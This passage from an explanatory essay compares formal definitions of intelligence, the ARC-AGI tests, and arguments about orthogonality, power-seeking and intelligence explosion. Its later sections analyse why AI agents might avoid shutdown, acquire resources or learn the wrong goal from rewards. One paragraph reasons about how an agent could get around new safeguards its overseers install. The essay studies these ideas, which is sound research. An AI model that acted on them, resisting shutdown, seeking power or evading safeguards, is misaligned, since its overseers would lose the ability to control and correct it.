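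The test's weak point is its control for priors. The designers can ensure that core knowledge is enough to solve a puzzle, but not that a machine has only that knowledge. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force, trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a subtler method. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The secret puzzles are then new to the model but of a familiar kind, so a high score can reflect this extra training rather than efficient learning. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not.

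The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Its designers made the secret games differ in kind from the public ones, and they check how similar each new game is to the others with a rough, practical measure related to Kolmogorov complexity. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar. The foundation also planned to reserve its official scores for general-purpose systems without a harness, which is extra software that developers put around a model to help it. One harness raised a model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the success was largely due to the people who built the harness.

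The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a typical good result among the ten members of the public who tried the game. If the human needed 10 actions to finish a level and the machine needs 100, the machine gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Trying things at random therefore lowers the score. As in the formula, thinking carries no penalty, because only moves in the game count as actions. Unlike the formula, the test cannot measure efficiency far above the human level. Its designers capped the credit for beating people, so that a lucky shortcut on one level would not distort the result, and the total cannot exceed 100%. A machine that learned ten times as efficiently as a person would score about the same as one that matched a person on every level.

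*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities that its games test. A player has to discover what counts as winning, but every model is given the goal of winning in the standard instructions. The games therefore test whether a system can work out what a given goal requires. They leave open where its goals come from, as Chollet did in 2019.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the worry that tests of this kind measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* similarly argues that the original grids suit human eyes and are not an especially natural form for a problem. Moving from grids to games only partly answers this, since a system could be good at both but poor at learning chemistry or a new language. Chollet's definition would count that as a failure if the scope included those tasks, so a high ARC score is evidence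 of efficient learning over a much smaller scope than he had in mind.

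## How would the four definitions rank the same systems?

Definitions with similar wording can rank the same systems differently, depending on what each definition rewards and what it counts against a system. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Bostrom similarly defines it as skill at means-ends reasoning "in general". Yudkowsky and Chollet both make efficiency part of intelligence.

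| | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimization | Instrumental rationality | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns credit | Total reward | Outcomes that the agent ranks highly | Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends | Reaching a required skill in situations that training did not cover |
| What counts as a cost | Nothing directly, though slow learners lose reward | Time, computing power and other resources, or prior design work | Nothing | Relevant information, from priors or experience |
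| How breadth enters | A sum over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | As a requirement, with no rule for measuring it | Through the words "in general" | An average over a stated scope, normally human tasks |
| Where the goal comes from | The environment's rewards | The agent's preferences | The agent's final goals | The task |
| Does prior knowledge lower the score? | No | Perhaps, if design work counts | No | Yes |

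The row on goals makes universal intelligence look more distinctive than it has to be. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post, notes that the same method works as easily with a general utility function as with rewards.

### Six systems

The comparison below covers six systems:

- AlphaZero, as the trained program that plays chess.
- A lookup table like Chollet's, but filled with unlimited examples of good play from every task its makers can think of. It copies the response recorded for the most similar situation.
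- Biological evolution, as a process that tries out variants and keeps those that reproduce.
- A five-year-old child.
- AIXI, the ideal agent that nobody can build.
- A large language model of 2026, trained on vast data. Its training is over, but it can still pick up patterns from what a user shows it.

No one can calculate the scores, so most of these ranks are inferences from the definitions. Rank 1 is the most intelligent, and a range means the definition does not settle the order.

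| System | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimization | Instrumental rationality | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 1 | No verdict | 1 | No verdict |
| Lookup table | 2 | 5 | No verdict | 4–5 |
| Large model | 3–4 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| Child | 3–4 | 1–2 | 3 | 1 |
| Evolution | 5 | 3–4 | 5 | 3 |
| AlphaZero | 6 | 3–4 | 4 | 4–5 |

### Universal intelligence

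AIXI comes first because it is defined as the agent with the highest score. The lookup table comes second because a big enough table of stored moves can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, as long as it covers the simple environments, which carry most of the weight. A table for a single game would drop to AlphaZero's level.

The child and the model can both notice simple patterns and exploit them. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but would not guess about harder ones without experiments. The model has an advantage because the measure takes each agent as it is at the start, with no penalty for prior training. Ranking the two would require testing both on a large sample of simulated environments, which is how Legg and Hutter hoped to turn their definition into a practical test.

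Evolution would select for reward if reproduction depended on it, as in animal breeding. It would then find simple patterns over many generations but miss most of the early rewards. It would probably still rank above AlphaZero, which would do about as badly as random choice in nearly everything except chess. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below their very basic learner for the same reason.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

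The model can write software and solve mathematical problems that no five-year-old could follow, and it does so in seconds or minutes. If only the resources used during the task count, the model probably ranks first. If the resources used to train it also count, it loses much of this lead. But then it seems only fair to count the billions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for comparing training with evolution.

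Evolution works across domains, but so wastefully that Yudkowsky called it "the degenerate case of design with intelligence equal to zero". AlphaZero is far more efficient but can do only one thing. Ranking them requires deciding whether a system that solves many problems should rank above one that solves a few of them optimally, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* calls a "narrow-general dilemma". Yudkowsky requires breadth but doesn't say how to weigh it against depth, so his definition doesn't settle the order. The lookup table has breadth, but it needs a gigantic memory, and somebody or something else had to work out the choice recorded in each entry. It therefore scores badly whether one divides performance by resources or by design work.

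AIXI gets three different scores. Its optimization power divided by its unlimited computation is zero. Divided by design work, it is enormous, because AIXI's definition fits on one line. Yudkowsky's remark about prior optimization, read literally, measures how much design it would take to match a system with the same resources. AIXI's score is then tiny, because matching it with unlimited computing power takes hardly any design. His fallback, comparing minds that have equal resources, can't be used to compare AIXI with real systems, since none could have its resources.

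### Instrumental rationality

AIXI comes first again because it considers every possible future before it acts. The model comes second because it can predict and plan in far more subjects than the child, who comes third. The child is better at some things, such as finding its way around a cluttered room, and Bostrom does not say how to weigh these against the model's strengths, but the model's lead elsewhere is large. The amount of training it needed does not affect its rank here. AlphaZero comes fourth because it plans superbly, but only within one game. Evolution comes last because it keeps whatever has already worked, without predicting or planning.

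The lookup table is the hardest system to rank because copying a recorded plan gets the same result as making one. If "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning" describes results, the table ranks near the top. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence supports this reading, since it leaves open how the intellect works. If the phrase describes a process, the table has none of the skill, because all the reasoning happened before anyone filled it. Bostrom didn't need to choose between these readings, since a machine that achieves its goals is equally dangerous whether it makes plans or copies them.

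### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The child comes first because people can learn a wide range of new tasks from little experience. Chollet would control for a child's innate knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects persist, but he regards innate strategies for learning as part of intelligence.

The model's vast training data lowers its score mainly by leaving fewer tasks that are really new to it. The direct effect is smaller, because the formula penalizes only information that is relevant to a task, and most of the data is about other things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that definitions of this family compare a system's data efficiency, not its peak performance, with an ordinary person's, which makes them hard to satisfy by accumulating training data. Second place is provisional. Chollet recommends comparing systems only if they can learn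 the same tasks, can reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge, and the child and the model clearly do not start with similar knowledge.

Evolution starts with almost no knowledge and copes with new situations, so it scores above zero, but it learns very slowly. Chollet describes it as an "extremely low-bandwidth" way of getting information from the environment into genes, and his formula penalizes a learner again for information it failed to absorb the first time. He also remarks that evolution, like markets and science, fits many accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call it intelligent because it isn't human-like enough. He limits his measure to human tasks, which leaves out most of what evolution does, so ranking it third is a loose judgment.

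Chollet's formula cannot score AlphaZero as a trained program, which in his terms is a skill program. It scores the intelligent system, which here is the learning algorithm that produced the program. That algorithm would score badly. The shortest program that plays perfect chess would search every possible continuation, and it would need little besides the rules. AlphaZero's learning algorithm has the rules from the start, so it begins with nearly the whole solution, and the generalization difficulty is almost zero. The short program would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, but the formula ignores computation. For the same reason, the formula would give a good human player who knows the rules almost no credit for chess, even though Chollet infers that such a player is intelligent.

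The lookup table also scores almost zero, because its numerator is close to zero. Its data are so dense that the simplest program that handles the recorded situations also handles nearly all the others, which leaves almost nothing to generalize. The amount of data does not explain the low score. A table that stores everything never has to receive the same information twice, so its priors and experience together cannot exceed 1, the amount of information in the whole solution.

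AIXI has no official score because the formula treats the system as a program, and no program can implement AIXI. It would presumably do well, since it makes full use of every observation and the formula ignores how much computation a system uses. Chollet warns that a system which always picks the simplest rule consistent with its data will fail when something new comes up. In his example, a point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and a point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. AIXI would probably make the same mistake as the simple rule at first, but it never discards a rule that still fits the data, so it could switch to the longer program's rule straight away.

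### Where the rankings agree and where they split

AlphaZero ranks below the child in every column, although it would beat any child or adult at chess, because skill in one narrow domain isn't enough under any of the definitions. All four also take the goal as given, so a system isn't ranked lower for having a trivial goal, though under universal intelligence it is ranked lower if its goal is something other than reward. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) says that Legg and Hutter implicitly treat intelligence as separable from goals, and the same is true of the other three definitions.

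Planning also counts toward both universal intelligence and instrumental rationality, though only Bostrom's definition mentions it. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom. An agent that plans ahead will climb, which raises its universal intelligence score.

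The definitions differ most on skill that comes from the data and design people put into a system. The lookup table has only this kind of skill, and it ranks second under universal intelligence but scores close to zero under Chollet's formula. Bostrom's definition, at least if read as being about results, agrees with Legg and Hutter's.

Yudkowsky's ranking depends on how his definition is read. Suppose two programs do equally well on the same hardware, but engineers spent years building task-specific tricks into one and only a few days on the other. Bostrom would call them equally intelligent because they are equally skilled. One reading of Yudkowsky's remark divides by prior optimization, which puts the second program far ahead. Chollet would also rank the second program's learning ability higher, provided that it had learned what the engineers built into the first. On this reading, Yudkowsky's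 definition is closer to Chollet's than to Bostrom's, though he wrote it eleven years before Chollet's. The two programs would be equal on the literal reading, and also if we divided by the resources used to run them. Yudkowsky offered the version that resembles Chollet's as an alternative and never worked it out.

A definition that gives full credit for skill, regardless of how a system acquired it, may also be too loose. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, existing systems may trivially pass performance-based definitions of artificial general intelligence.

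### Measures that combine the two approaches

Several researchers have tried to keep the breadth of Legg and Hutter's definition while accounting for the resources an agent uses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed two measures based on theirs. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a chosen distribution over both. An evaluator can therefore give substantial weight to real environments and human goals, which universal intelligence does not do. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" adjusts this measure for the computational resources the agent uses to achieve its goals. Goertzel also proposed a separate measure of a system's generality, which would make it easier to distinguish a powerful specialist from a weak generalist.

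Goertzel's efficient version is close to Yudkowsky's definition, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) uses a phrase of Goertzel's alongside "efficient cross-domain optimization" to describe general intelligence. AIXI would no longer rank first. The lookup table could still rank high unless the measure counted memory heavily, because finding an entry takes little computation and the table was filled beforehand. Goertzel's measure therefore combines Legg and Hutter's definition with Yudkowsky's, but leaves out Chollet's concern with skill that comes from prior knowledge or training data. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does something similar with energy. It replaces the infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks, weights performance on each task by difficulty, and adds up the results. The total depends on both the algorithm and the hardware that runs it.

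Pei Wang, another AI researcher, made scarcity part of his definition. By his 2019 version, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* quotes, an information-processing system is intelligent insofar as it can adapt to its surroundings despite "insufficient knowledge and resources". This condition excludes both systems at the top of the universal intelligence ranking, because AIXI has unlimited resources and the lookup table has all the knowledge it needs. Legg and Hutter knew an earlier version from 1995. When they dismissed resource limits, they suggested that the limits were perhaps only superfluous in three of the four definitions they had quoted, all except Wang's.

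In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers by Monett and Lewis, 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of nine definitions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that adaptation is too broad, since bacteria adapt and tardigrades survive freezing, and that it neglects planning for the future. More important for the risk argument, Wang's adaptation concerns effort rather than outcome. A system can make the best use of what little it has and still fail, so high intelligence in his sense would not by itself make a machine powerful.

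The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has connections to both sides. In the late 1990s he developed the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter call a relative of universal intelligence. It asks for the missing letters in sequences rated by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. The test uses a computable measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Each question also has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. People have taken the test with plausible results, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that test-takers only observe and predict, while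 success in the world also requires action.

Chollet relates his generalization difficulty to Hernández-Orallo's later measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty, the effort needed to construct a solution. He rejects Hernández-Orallo's "universal psychometrics", which aims to test people, animals and machines alike, because he thinks a measure of intelligence needs a human scope. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes both Hernández-Orallo's 2017 definition and Legg and Hutter's as performance over many tasks, with more weight on simple ones. It criticizes both for lacking a computable set of tasks whose difficulty is explicit. Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had supplied such a set for letter sequences, so the criticism applies better to the general definitions than to his tests. The paper's own tasks combine simple rules, and their difficulty depends on which rules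 are withheld and how many. The paper describes even its hardest level as only a small step towards what Chollet calls broad generalization.

Recent comparisons disagree about how far apart the original definitions are. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* says that Chollet's definition descends from Legg and Hutter's, whereas Chollet says his approach "represents a very different perspective" from theirs and from the C-Test. Both descriptions are fair, because the definitions share their mathematics but use program length for different purposes. Legg and Hutter use it to weight each environment, while Chollet uses it to measure how much of the answer a system already had. *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six definitions and prefers a different one, the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

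*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) attempts the fullest combination of breadth and efficiency. It defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" across environments. "Adaptive reach" is its term for how widely a system can act, and "acquisition efficiency" is the energy efficiency with which the system gains the structure. But the paper leaves open how to measure useful structure, so the definition cannot yet rank the child against the model either.

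## What must an AI have for orthogonality and instrumental convergence to hold?

All four definitions take a system's goal as given. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is a claim about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and instrumental convergence is a claim about which means it would choose. Both theses depend on assumptions about what an AI is like, but it isn't obvious that they require it to learn efficiently.

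### A search that can serve any goal

Bostrom argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. The search needs some way to compare plans, but it works the same way whichever plans rank highest. For example, a navigation program that finds the fastest route can use the same map and method to find the cheapest one if it compares tolls and fuel instead of minutes.

Bostrom accepts a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, though Bostrom doesn't rely on that view.

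In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a slightly narrower thesis, that for any given goal there could be a highly intelligent agent with that goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also thought "intelligence" had too many connotations, and preferred "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality". The choice of word affects how the opposing view sounds. It seems plausible that all rational beings would arrive at the same morality, but absurd that all super-efficient algorithms would carry out the same task.

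Armstrong used "efficiency" to mean solving problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, an idea he took from Pei Wang. This differs somewhat from Chollet's efficiency, because Armstrong's test is whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations. An agent that needed an enormous amount of training would pass if it was effective afterwards.

Armstrong starts with ideal agents. An agent like AIXI will pursue any utility function it is given, so the orthogonality thesis is almost trivial for ideal agents. To extend the thesis to real machines, he imagines an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that has to design a machine small enough to exist in our world and able to achieve the agent's goal. The ideal agent would find the best possible design. But this doesn't show that the best design would be highly intelligent, which is the point a critic would dispute.

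Armstrong then turns to machines that people could build. People already have a huge variety of goals, and they will adopt almost any other as a means of earning a wage or surviving a threat. Being threatened does not make them less capable. Armstrong suggests combining the threatener and the threatened in one machine. A capable part would care about its own survival, and a simple program would check its progress towards some arbitrary goal and punish it for failing. The arrangement might not last, since the capable part would have a reason to disable the program that threatens it.

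His argument about oracles is stronger. An oracle is a superintelligent system that only answers questions, including questions about what a given action would lead to. A human-level AI with any goal could ask it about each available action and take the one whose predicted result best serves that goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why it would help only some questioners. The argument assumes that a system can become that good at predicting the world without acquiring goals of its own.

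### Where Chollet's formalism puts the goal

Chollet's formalism separates ability from goals even more sharply, because the task supplies the goal. Suppose one task gives a robot points for stacking boxes neatly, and another gives it points for knocking the stacks over. The robot's intelligence depends on how efficiently it learns each task, regardless of whether the goal is worth pursuing.

This does not establish that an efficient learner could take on any goal. Chollet's measure averages over a chosen scope of tasks, so a system might learn some of them quickly and others slowly. A score is also different from a final goal. After training, the finished skill program responds to situations, and the formalism doesn't specify whether it pursues a goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward corresponds to the score. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers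 Tend To Seek Power*, caution that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will keep trying to maximize reward in new situations. The risk argument needs an agent that keeps a goal across situations, and a system can learn efficiently with or without one.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, but the danger depends on which ones developers train. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers specify the goal directly. Training produces goals indirectly, by rewarding some behaviour, and this can go wrong in more than one way.

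In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives examples of two ways training can go wrong. Sometimes the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted, as when an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Sometimes the agent learns the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests in an environment with plenty of keys.

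Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into catastrophic ones. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects fewer misunderstandings as training covers a broader range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how it would act with real power, so his point about broad training is stronger.

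An efficient learner would need fewer examples to settle on a goal, but it could still settle on the wrong one. If the training examples reward collecting keys and opening chests equally, no learner can tell from the rewards alone which goal the designers meant.

### Why different goals could lead to the same means

Omohundro's 2008 list of drives includes self-improvement, rational decision-making, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He also expects agents to protect their utility functions and the way they measure utility. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For similar reasons, both argue that these things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals.

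Self-preservation helps an agent achieve a goal that extends into the future, but keeping that goal may matter even more. A software agent can make exact copies of itself, and a copy with the same goal would pursue it just as well.

Better thinking and better technology help an agent choose plans and carry them out, but both use resources. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

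Acquiring resources is the most worrying instrumental goal, because even an agent with a modest final goal could have a use for more of them. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made exactly 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion assumes an agent with no serious rivals and the technology to spread through space using few resources. An agent without that technology may need too many resources to expand, and one whose competitors have already taken the resources may have nowhere to expand.

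### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Agents with different goals could still share a means of achieving them, such as staying switched on. Suppose an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If the rewards for the five states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Being off is therefore best for 20% of goals, and staying on is best for the other 80%. An agent with one of those goals doesn't have to value survival itself, because it needs to stay on to reach the state it wants most.

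*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends on its state and always acts optimally. The proof doesn't require the rewards to be independent, because it compares each assignment of rewards with its own rearrangements. Suppose one set of options contains a copy of another set, and possibly more. Whenever an assignment makes the smaller set better, swapping the matching rewards gives an assignment that makes the larger set better. Among all the rearrangements, the larger set is therefore better at least as often as the smaller one.

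The result applies to shutdown because an agent that has shut down can't reach any other state. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, and there are at least two other states where it could stay, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the maze and the ghosts but consider all possible reward functions. Most still favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player stays on one final screen while a living one can reach thousands of other outcomes.

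They also define an agent's power in a state, by how well it could do from there on average over many possible reward functions:

power = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total reward from this state − reward for being in it now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward, and the subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

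An agent must give some weight to future rewards for the number of later options to affect its choices. If its discount factor, γ, is 0, it considers only the next reward. It is then equally likely to prefer a path with many later options or one with few, as long as the rewards are independent.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and often can't observe everything around them. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

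### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any procedure whose decision depends on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can redirect its choice. In a simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and the reward function assigns these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make it better to stay alive. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set.

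They apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game where the player has five possible first actions. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. This is the same ratio as in the switched-off example.

The result requires very little intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli's examples of retargetable procedures include one that picks an outcome at random and one that picks death if a number from 1 to 6 is 1 and survival otherwise. Neither procedure plans, so an agent can "tend to seek power" in this sense without working out that power is useful. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable, so the result does not cover it.

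Developers want general AI that they can direct to many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this flexibility can produce a tendency to seek power. Chollet's intelligent systems are flexible in the same way, since they write a new program for each new scoring rule, and his measure reflects how little information it takes to redirect them. But a system that needs a million examples to switch tasks is also retargetable, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not depend on efficient learning.

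### From useful to dangerous

Thorstad separates three claims, none of which implies the next: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The risk argument needs the third claim, and he thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

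He challenges the counting argument with a variation called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the five-state example had sixteen dream states alongside the four active ones, 80% of goals would favour Dreamland. If agents would behave like that, designers could remove the threat by offering them Dreamland. But if agents would regard all the dream states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

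This is a good objection to counting states alone, but one can repair the argument by asking which states a goal would distinguish. An agent that cares about paperclips would hardly care which sheep it was counting, but would care a great deal about which active state it reached. The repair assumes that the agent's goal concerns the outside world and that the agent would do more for the goal than whoever carried on without it.

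Thorstad also asks why rearrangements of a goal should matter. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes somebody who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, even if most rearrangements of an AI's goal favour staying switched on, training may be unlikely to produce them. Turner and colleagues had accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argued that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

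The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if nobody knows anything about an agent's desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his answer, which is that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but don't guarantee that it will choose either. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

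Tarsney (2025) gives a partial answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and has some preferences, but that an observer has no idea which outcomes it prefers. In his simplest definition of power, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same gambles over outcomes and at least one more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to choose it if it expands the agent's options in every direction. Survival usually gives more power than destruction, because a surviving agent could get roughly the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

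Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also show when an agent would take a risk to gain power. An agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that expands its options in every direction.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so the power each option gives an agent may not determine which one it picks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome will take the first option to rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome will take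 the second, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or had a lot to lose by trying. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little help in predicting what AIs will do if even the most powerful agents can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

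In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that Gallow may have blocked some arguments that assume total ignorance of an AI's goals. They suggest making assumptions about the AI's surroundings instead. If people constantly destroy AIs, replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals, an AI that wants to survive is more likely to do something catastrophic. They only need this to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points, which is much easier to defend than the claim that most goals lead to catastrophe.

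### Which of the required properties depend on efficient learning?

The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent's goal can vary separately from its ability, but instrumental convergence requires more than this if it is to predict what the agent will deliberately do.

| Property | Why it matters | Role of learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A persistent goal | Gives the agent a reason to survive and to keep the goal | Irrelevant |
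| A model of its own situation | Lets the agent recognize that people could switch it off | Helpful |
| Planning over long horizons | Makes later options worth a cost now | Helpful |
| A wide range of available actions | Gives the agent something to lose by shutting down | Mostly irrelevant |

A chess program whose goal ends with the game has no reason to stay on afterwards. Designers can write a longer-lasting goal into the system without it having to learn anything. Fast learning could even make a goal less persistent, if what the agent learns changes that goal.

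To protect itself, an agent also has to know that it runs on a computer and that people can turn the computer off. A language model can learn this from a vast amount of text, even if it learns inefficiently. Learning efficiency matters more for details that no text contains, such as which overseer has the authority to stop the agent.

Planning over a long horizon depends partly on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, which designers can set directly. Carrying out a long plan is harder because the agent has to adjust as circumstances change. The agent's range of actions depends largely on what people connect it to, such as the internet, a bank account or a robot arm, though it may still have to learn how to use them.

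An agent may need to learn efficiently when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. Suppose an agent can get around every safeguard in its training data, and its overseers install a new kind. If they intervene after three attempts, an agent that needs two attempts to learn how the safeguard works will succeed, while one that needs a thousand will fail. The slower agent might still manage if it could practise on a simulation, where failed attempts would use only computing time, or if it already understood the underlying technology well enough to work out a solution. So efficient learning is necessary only when the obstacle is new, there are few chances to learn about it, and the agent has no other way to make up for its lack of experience. An AI that tried to take power from people would probably face such obstacles repeatedly, because people losing control would try things that nobody had tried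 before.

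## Does an intelligence explosion depend on learning efficiency?

An AI that improves AI also faces unfamiliar problems, and efficient learning would help it solve them. Whether an intelligence explosion requires efficient learning depends on what AI research involves and how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### The ability that Good's argument needs

Good's ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. For an explosion, each new machine must also be a better designer than the one that designed it, until machines far exceed human intelligence. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

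The only skill that matters in an intelligence explosion is designing AI. A machine could start one by designing AI better than any person, even if it couldn't write a sonnet or read a balance sheet. Concluding that machines would surpass people at everything requires assuming that the machines it designs are also good at other things.

Repeated improvement also doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than 22% better than the first. An explosion follows only if the gains don't shrink too quickly, though Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

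### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was how large these gains would be, measured as the rate of return on cognitive work reinvested in AI. An AI can put some of its cognitive work into making AI larger, faster or better designed. The improved AI does more cognitive work, some of which can be reinvested in the same way.

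Suppose the level of intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to *I*^*r*. The exponent *r* is how strongly the current level affects further progress.

| *r* | Level at time 1 | Level at time 1.9 | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | Continues, but by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Continues at the same percentage |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Becomes infinite at time 2 |

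Nothing real becomes infinite, so a limit that the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would constrain growth before time 2. But the levels at time 1 are still fairly similar, so someone watching the early growth could easily misjudge the later growth.

The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky compares AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If they had all arrived promptly, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software can use the improvement at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait.

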